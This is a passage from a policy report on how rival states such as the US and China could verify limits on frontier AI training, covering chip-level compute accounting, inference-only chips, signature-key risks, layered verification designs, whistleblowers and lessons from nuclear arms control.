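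Petrie and Aarne avoid this by attaching a table to each message, with a separate count for every chip that could have influenced the data. Chip A receives a table listing 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Where its own table already has a count for a chip, it keeps the larger of the two. It then adds up the counts to get the correct total of 3,000. A table for a million chips takes up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

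A developer could still disguise the results of an earlier run as new training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would hash all outside data and accept large amounts only if an auditor had examined them or the hash was already several months old. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer aiming for 10^27 would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which would add more than two years.

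The table counts everything that could have contributed to a model, so it may include unrelated work that a chip did since it last restarted. It can also leave out failed attempts to generate synthetic data, if the chip never sent the results on, although the European Commission's guidelines include them. Regulators would have to adjust either the legal definition or the count.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares FlexHEG with two other designs for counting operations on chips.

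| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks | Each holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works | The blocks are spread over the chip, with no single enclosure around them |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | A separate processor monitors data and instructions | It is a single point of failure and may slow the chip's traffic |
| Existing performance counters | Firmware reads counters already present on chips such as the H100 | Engineers made them for debugging, and an owner may be able to alter the readings |

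The small blocks would take up little space. Ten thousand of them, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would equal at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. As of April 2026, on-chip metering had no working prototype.

Some rules depend on the kind of work a chip does rather than how much of it. For these rules, Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor would repeat a random selection of these operations and compare the results. A log of every operation would soon become too large for one device, since 100,000 chips would together add about 1 GB a second. The processors would have to split the task of summarising it. Engineers still have to find out how the processors could do this and reliably recognise forbidden training.

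### Logging, blocking and changing the rules

A chip can log its work, which gives the verifier evidence after the owner breaks a rule, or block forbidden work, which prevents the breach. Trusted execution environments mostly support logging, because an owner who wants no record can run other software outside them.

If a blocking system mistakes a compliant training run for a violation, a data centre may stand idle, whereas the same mistake in a logging system leads inspectors to ask questions. The rules for a blocking system therefore have to be much more precise, and the owner will care far more about who can change them.

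FlexHEG would accept an update to its rules only if enough of the named parties had signed it, such as four out of five governments. An update could change who has to approve the next one. To stop owners from ignoring new rules, each chip would need a new licence at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and each licence would work only with a stated version of the rules or a later one. Owners could deliver licences over a one-way connection, so the chips would not need internet access.

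If the United States and China both had to sign every licence renewal, neither could impose a rule alone, but either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne suggest a basic set of rules that nobody could revoke, under which a chip without a licence would keep working at reduced speed. However, engineers could not repair a security flaw in those rules without the cooperation of the chips' owners.

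### Time needed to build it

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for this decade. They estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it to their leading designs. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for frontier training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Devices added to existing servers might be ready in two to four years if they proved easy to fit. The research would cost between $10 million and $100 million, far less than a large data centre.

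A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. If chipmakers had started at the end of 2026, wide deployment would be complete between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments that want hardware verification sooner would have to use existing attestation, which has known weaknesses, or devices outside the chips.

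### The hardwired pause

A verifier would have much less to monitor if most chips could not train AI models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" on training frontier models. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and make inference-only chips instead. Three of the researchers claim in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more.

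Unlike inference, training needs a backward pass and a way to store changed weights. An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training needs, and could also be limited to running models that officials had approved. The most restrictive kind has one model's structure and weights built into its circuits, so the owner cannot replace them. A chip with rewritable weights would be less secure, because the owner could train a model on it using methods that need only the forward calculations of inference, though these methods are much less efficient.

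Chips with built-in models already exist. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that the HC1, made by Taalas, performs ten times as well as a GPU. It runs a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so a model with 400 billion would need about 50 chips of the same capacity. Few companies want to buy hardware that becomes obsolete with the next model, but the Berkeley authors expect a pause to make such chips more attractive. If testers found a dangerous ability in a built-in model after the chip was made, the owner could not correct the weights and might have to scrap the chip.

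With chips of this kind, much of the checking would move from data centres to factories. Inspectors could compare random samples with the approved design and count the chips each factory produced. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that halting production is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated, and that secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a new manufacturing method could end this concentration.

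Existing chips are harder to verify. Owners would have to register them and accept checks that the chips were not being used for training, until inference-only chips had replaced them. William Fithian, a co-author of Plan A, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. He argues that an operation of that size would be hard to hide. But Plan A estimates that a search would miss about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip used for Astra was worth 2.5 H100s, those hidden chips could repeat the run in three to five months, provided that one state controlled all of them and could use them in secret.

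Better algorithms would make hidden training easier every year. At the eight-month halving rate used earlier, the compute needed would halve 15 times in ten years, and about eight H100-equivalents could then repeat Astra's training in its original time. This is an extreme extrapolation, since researchers need computing power to find better algorithms and the pause would take much of it away. Still, a decade-long pause is plausible only if it slows research as well as chip production. In the Berkeley paper, the pause's duration depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. The proposal would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips openly, and any better algorithms published there would help a hidden project too.

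A common objection to pauses is that chips keep accumulating. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's warning that unused computing power could cause a very rapid advance once an agreement ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that growing compute also shortens the time a cheater needs to overtake the frontier at which others have paused. In its main example, two rivals have reason to keep cooperating for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. The hardwired pause answers this objection better than a pause that lets factories keep making the same chips as before, because chips built during a hardwired pause would be nearly useless for training afterwards.

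The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance. The paper acknowledges that governments may lose patience, that the count of existing chips may be incomplete, and that today's leading developers could become monopolists. The plan also lets approved models help with AI research, a gap it shares with every inference-only rule.

### Back doors and trust in the maker

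Chips that can report on their owners or stop working easily arouse suspicion. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing calls by American legislators for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches" and argued that these would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

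Outsiders have difficulty verifying what an AI chip can do because its design is a trade secret, and even a published design does not show what the factory made. The FlexHEG design would keep the part that must be trusted small. Its developers would publish the guarantee processor's design and code, and inspectors would scan randomly chosen chips to check that they matched. Each enclosure could also hold guarantee processors from several manufacturers and follow the majority's decision. A single dishonest manufacturer could then not approve forbidden work, although the extra processors might give a saboteur more ways to interrupt permitted work. The system that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

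Whoever controls the chip maker's signing key can issue a certificate for a chip that does not exist, or for an ordinary computer set up to imitate a real chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party watch the manufacturing and publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that others could check that the lists match.

States could also avoid shared chips and rely on outside equipment that each side builds for itself, as in the Oxford gateway and the sealed replay room. However, this equipment can monitor only what crosses a cable.

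### How long signature keys last

Attestation, secure boot and licences all depend on digital signatures. Most chips now use signature schemes that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one, but a chip installed in 2027 under a ten-year agreement would have to produce trustworthy signatures until 2037. Anyone with such a computer could calculate the maker's secret key from its public key, then sign firmware that all the maker's chips would accept. Ounsworth (2025) called this danger "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a post on a cryptographers' forum. Software updates may not remove it, because some chips have the public key fixed in their circuits, as would one version of the small security blocks described above.

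On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices treated the danger from recent AI discoveries as serious, but said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat to the cryptography they affect. The offices did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone can now forge the signatures of existing AI chips.

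On the same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography at once. It warned that algorithms built into hardware "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" (quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). Equipment bought without this protection might need costly replacement. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, new commercial equipment for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and operators must retire older equipment that cannot run them by 2030. These rules do not cover commercial AI data centres, but a verification agreement would face the same choice between fitting new keys early and replacing chips later.

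The replacement schemes may eventually be broken too. For signatures, the NSA specifies ML-DSA, which relies on mathematical structures called lattices. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack on the type of lattice ML-DSA uses. The attack beats existing ones only for keys much larger than those in real use, and a panel of cryptographers found that it falls far short of breaking the standard, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. Anthropic said the result still lowers long-term confidence in these lattices.

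A cautious designer could therefore require two signatures on every update, one using ML-DSA and one using SLH-DSA, a standard based on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. The NSA also advises buyers to leave enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. But a chip checks that an instruction to accept a new key is genuine by verifying a signature made with the old key, so the parties would have to change keys before anyone could forge that signature.

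## Combining the methods in an international agreement

Each method described so far leaves some way to cheat, so an agreement between rival states would have to combine several. Suppose the United States and China agree that each will declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP and let the other monitor it. Smaller runs and inference stay unregulated. Each government is responsible for the companies on its territory, and each suspects that the other might help a company cheat.

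### How fast a cheater could finish

Detection comes in time if the other side can respond before the cheater has gained much from the new model. The time available for detection depends on the number of chips. The table assumes, as before, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation.

| Breach | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Methods most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
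| A declared run that is larger than stated | Depends on the run | Replay, compute accounting |
| A secret run on 100,000 chips at declared sites | 29 days | Traffic records, power meters, replay |
| A secret run on 20,000 hidden chips | 145 days | Chip tracking, intelligence, insiders |
| A secret run on 300,000 hidden chips | 10 days | Chip tracking, intelligence, insiders |

At declared sites, the verifier can choose how often to check. A quarterly audit might not discover the 29-day run until two months after it ended, while weekly sampling would be much faster. If a country had declared 10 million chips, the secret run would take up 1% of their chip-hours, and a random sample of 300 chip-hours in the first week would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. The verifier would still need a reliable way to tell what each sampled chip had been used for.

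At hidden sites, the verifier has to wait for a clue. Suppose intelligence agencies and insiders together have a 10% chance each week of exposing a secret run. They would have an 89% chance of exposing the 145-day run, but only about a 14% chance of exposing the 10-day run. The best chance of stopping the faster run is before it starts, because a state would probably need months or years to divert 300,000 chips.

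For the test case, the two countries would therefore need at least a chip register with factory inspections, traffic records and replay at declared data centres, and some access to people who might know about undeclared centres.

### Four complete designs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could check compliance alone if fully built. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of detecting a breach, a cheater would escape all six only 1.6% of the time.

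The layers are unlikely to be that independent. Taps and power meters cover only buildings that the verifier knows about, so a hidden data centre would mainly have to escape the three layers that rely on people. If each of those independently had a 30% chance of detecting it, together they would have a 66% chance. A state that could silence whistleblowers could probably also coach its engineers for interviews, which would lower the chance further.

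Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines special-purpose devices in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to run confidential tests.

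Cankaya doubts that rival states could trust the same complex electronics. Researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips, according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Cankaya's design for MIRI therefore gives each side its own computers inside a sealed room and adds a third set trusted by an outside party. No result leaves the room unless all three sets agree. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as glass splitters and one-way links, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. If Cankaya is right, the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would need similar duplication.

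The MIRI design does not try to make cheating impossible. It assumes that a state wants to keep any cheating secret, and that it will comply if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If a state would lose three times what it hoped to gain by cheating if caught, a detection chance above one in three would be enough to deter it. But if the state could pass off half of all detections as technical faults, the required chance would rise to two in three. An attacker could also build a copy of the equipment and practise on it in private, so the only attacks tried on the real system might be ones that had already worked on the copy.

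Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, covers more of the problem than the MIRI design because it includes chip production and the search for existing chips. It also tries to limit what a state could gain by leaving the agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a switch that destroys chips the other acquired after the deal, or the countries could build new data centres on third-party territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A rival could then destroy the chips without attacking their owner's homeland.

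| Design | What it covers | What each side must trust | Cost and time | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Large-scale AI work at known and hidden sites | Depends on the layer: chip makers, jointly vetted devices or its own spies | Little preparation for the layers based on people, more research for the others | Technical layers that a capable state could still evade |
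| Harack and colleagues | Data centres of all sizes, including secret uses | Monitoring devices and a jointly inspected data centre | About five years of serious effort | Building a data centre that both sides trust |
| MIRI's low-trust system | Declared data centres | Its own computers, simple optical parts and the guards | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1%, and installation in weeks or months | Hidden sites, and telling faults from cheating |
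| Plan A | Chip production, existing chips and data centres | Declarations, devices, inspectors and auditors | Single-digit billions of dollars at first, then 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre | Chips that investigators never trace |

The costs of the MIRI design and Plan A are roughly compatible. At $40,000 each, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would be worth $800 billion, although newer chips provide the same computing for less. One per cent of that is $8 billion, which is within Plan A's range for the initial hardware. Cankaya's upper limit of 10% would be $80 billion. Cankaya's percentages and installation times are requirements for the design, so they are weak evidence of what it would cost or how long installation would take.

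The AI Futures Project calls its system "trustless". Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each side would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work and the body that settles disputes. Friedman adds that monitoring can detect a breach but cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology and the state's leaders change. Plan A's destructible data centres partly address this, since a state would lose new chips by leaving. But they also give each side a way to harm the other over a false accusation.

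### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A secret training run needs people to obtain chips, run the data centre and write the code. Suppose 500 people know about it, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of telling the verifier within a year. The chance that at least one of them tells is then 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A state would choose loyal accomplices, and it would need fewer of them as AI systems take over more research.

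Ordinary whistleblower laws are little help when the state is cheating, because the courts and police answer to the same government. An engineer who reported the cheating would need a confidential way to reach the foreign verifier and probably a safe place to live afterwards. The case of Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, shows both the value and the danger of defecting. After he fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq handed UN inspectors a large store of documents and disclosed much more about its biological weapons. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February and was killed in an attack within days.

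Regular interviews give engineers some protection, because meeting inspectors attracts less suspicion when it is required. The inspectors should choose the interviewees themselves and speak to them without an official present. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to do this, and to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews. Such rights are much easier to impose on a defeated country than to negotiate with a great power.

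Inspectors can ask several people about the same job and look for contradictions. If an engineer says that a cluster was under repair in March, the technician who supposedly repaired it should remember the work. A small team can rehearse its answers, but this gets harder as the team grows because there are more details to keep consistent. Better lie-detection technology might help too, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

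Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other state's permission. Their evidence is harder to use in public, since revealing it may expose sources or methods, and a third country may have no way to check it. It can also be wrong, as when the United States was confident before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In an AI agreement, intelligence would be safer as a reason to request an inspection than as proof of a breach.

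### What carries over from nuclear arms control

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried in the early 1960s to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. By 1963 they had lowered their demand to seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered two or three. The three governments never agreed on a number, and their treaty of August 1963 left underground tests legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance.

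In that dispute, the value of an inspection quota depended on the number of suspicious events. If one of 100 unexplained tremors were a nuclear test, three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. If better instruments reduced the unexplained tremors to ten, those chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Power meters and traffic records could similarly make a small quota of AI inspections more useful by accounting for most of a data centre's activity. Negotiators could also copy the 1963 compromise and regulate only what they can verify. The test case partly does this by exempting runs below 10^26 FLOP.

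The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a more detailed model. Its inspectors compare a state's declared nuclear material with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved material between visits. Compute accounting uses the same logic. The agency aims to detect the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium, about enough for a first bomb, within a month if the plutonium is already separated from spent fuel. An AI agreement could also set a quantity and a deadline, such as detecting 10^26 FLOP of undeclared training within ten days.

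Measurements of nuclear material are easier to repeat than measurements of computation. Inspectors who overlook plutonium this year may still find it in the building next year, but a verifier can examine a past chip-hour only if the prover committed to a record of it at the time. IAEA inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect particles that can reveal past uranium enrichment, but training leaves no comparable residue in an empty data centre.

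Iraq's nuclear programme shows the danger of checking only what a state declares. The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared material for years before inspectors discovered a large secret programme in 1991, after the Gulf War. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. But each state decides whether to accept it. If the United States and China checked only declared data centres at first and left the search for hidden ones until later, they would repeat this sequence and might find it hard to add the more intrusive powers.

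### Better detection and lost secrets

Critics of intrusive verification argue that a system able to detect any forbidden work must also be able to examine permitted work, including military secrets. Harack and colleagues call this tradeoff between detection and secrecy the central political challenge for some agreements. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the United States would lose its technological lead, but considers a race more dangerous.

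Designers of confidential systems reply that a verifier can check more evidence without learning more about its contents. If 1% of the records are false, doubling the sample from 300 to 600 raises the chance of catching at least one from 95% to 99.8%, and a sealed room could still release only a single "pass" or "fail". This is a good answer for routine checks if the room works as intended.

A failed check is harder to keep confidential. The investigators may need to see the record behind it, and a rigged device could send a signal by failing. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit and suggests agreeing on a maximum fault rate. At ten faults a month, a device could leak 120 bits a year, slightly less than the length of a common encryption key. Even a few bits can matter when the room holds weights and private data, so Cankaya wants stricter protection there than in the rest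 of the data centre.

States could protect their most sensitive work by exempting military data centres, but even a small exemption would undermine the test-case rule. One per cent of the world's AI chips is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The verifier would at least need to know how many chips were inside an exempt site and limit the data entering and leaving it. Even then, the verifier could not rule out a secret run whose results stayed there. A rule that covers military training therefore requires monitoring inside military sites, which may be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate.

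### Whether to start with inference

Engineers disagree about whether to finish inference-only verification first or develop verification of training at the same pace. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan that starts with inference. Countries declare their computing infrastructure, then temporarily stop all new training and negotiate the next stage during the pause. They would probably use inference-only verification to check the pause.

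Inference is easier to monitor than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model without exchanging much data with other groups, so the verifier needs to tap only the group's outside connections. To monitor training, the verifier must either enclose a whole cluster, which could contain 100,000 chips, or tap the much faster cables inside it. Inference-only checks could also give governments time to build something better. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that governments might need a year to introduce its strictest measures. With the delay those measures would cause, the total could be about two years.

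One commenter on the MIRI design, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, calls training "the harder half". Each training step depends on the previous one, so the commenter thinks the verifier cannot easily check a sample. Replay from saved checkpoints partly solves this, but nobody has tested it on a frontier run. The work on training will probably take longer, which is a reason to start it early.

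The commenter also objects that a single detection deters cheating only if an alarm reliably means that someone cheated. The objection applies to inference too, but training has more innocent causes of a mismatch, such as machines that fail and rejoin during a run.

The rule in the test case permits declared training runs, but inference-only verification cannot check whether a run is as large as its developer claims. Governments that left training verification until later could therefore verify a halt but could not supervise the restart. They could reduce this problem by confining large training runs to a few sites and using inference-only checks everywhere else. Until replay was ready, inspectors with access to the developer's records could watch the training sites, though this would put secrets at greater risk. Most of each country's chips might then need only the easier inference-only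 checks, so it is reasonable to build those first if work on training verification continues alongside.

### How ready the technology is

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary of the plan, says that its verification technology needs one to two years of development. A status review by Amodo Design suggests that this is optimistic. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that builds on the review, Amodo graded the engineering tasks needed for network taps and replay as follows:

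| Grade | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 4 | Replay algorithms, ways around irregular inference results |
| Not started | 6 | New taps and bandwidth limits, software for reproducible inference |
| Not on track | 7 | Security of replay servers, filters for hidden signals |
| Uncertain | 1 | Memory wipes |

These grades add up to 18, but *Fides* gives the total as 17, so one of its counts is probably wrong. Either way, fewer than a quarter of the tasks were active. Six tasks are entirely physical, including installing taps and guarding sites, so better software will not complete them.

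*Fides* has working software for some of the other tasks, tested on simulated data. In one demonstration, a simulated device hid a training step among its inference work. Each check had about a 46% chance of catching it, and ten checks together had a chance above 99.7%. The device did not adapt to avoid detection, and *Fides* describes its classifier as too simple to withstand a capable opponent.

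Tests on real equipment have begun. Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps and replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is testing methods on racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat those methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so the results should be more informative than a company's demonstration of its own product.

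According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions of confidential computing, which relies on the chips' own security features, are usually impractical for training or running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so states could start them first, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide a training run.

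### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but announced no way to verify this. The two governments have discussed AI since then, but as of December 2026 they do not appear to have published any agreement that lets either side inspect the other's data centres, count its chips or monitor its training runs.

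Harack and colleagues argue that governments should develop verification before they need it, because workable methods change which agreements are possible. They point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.
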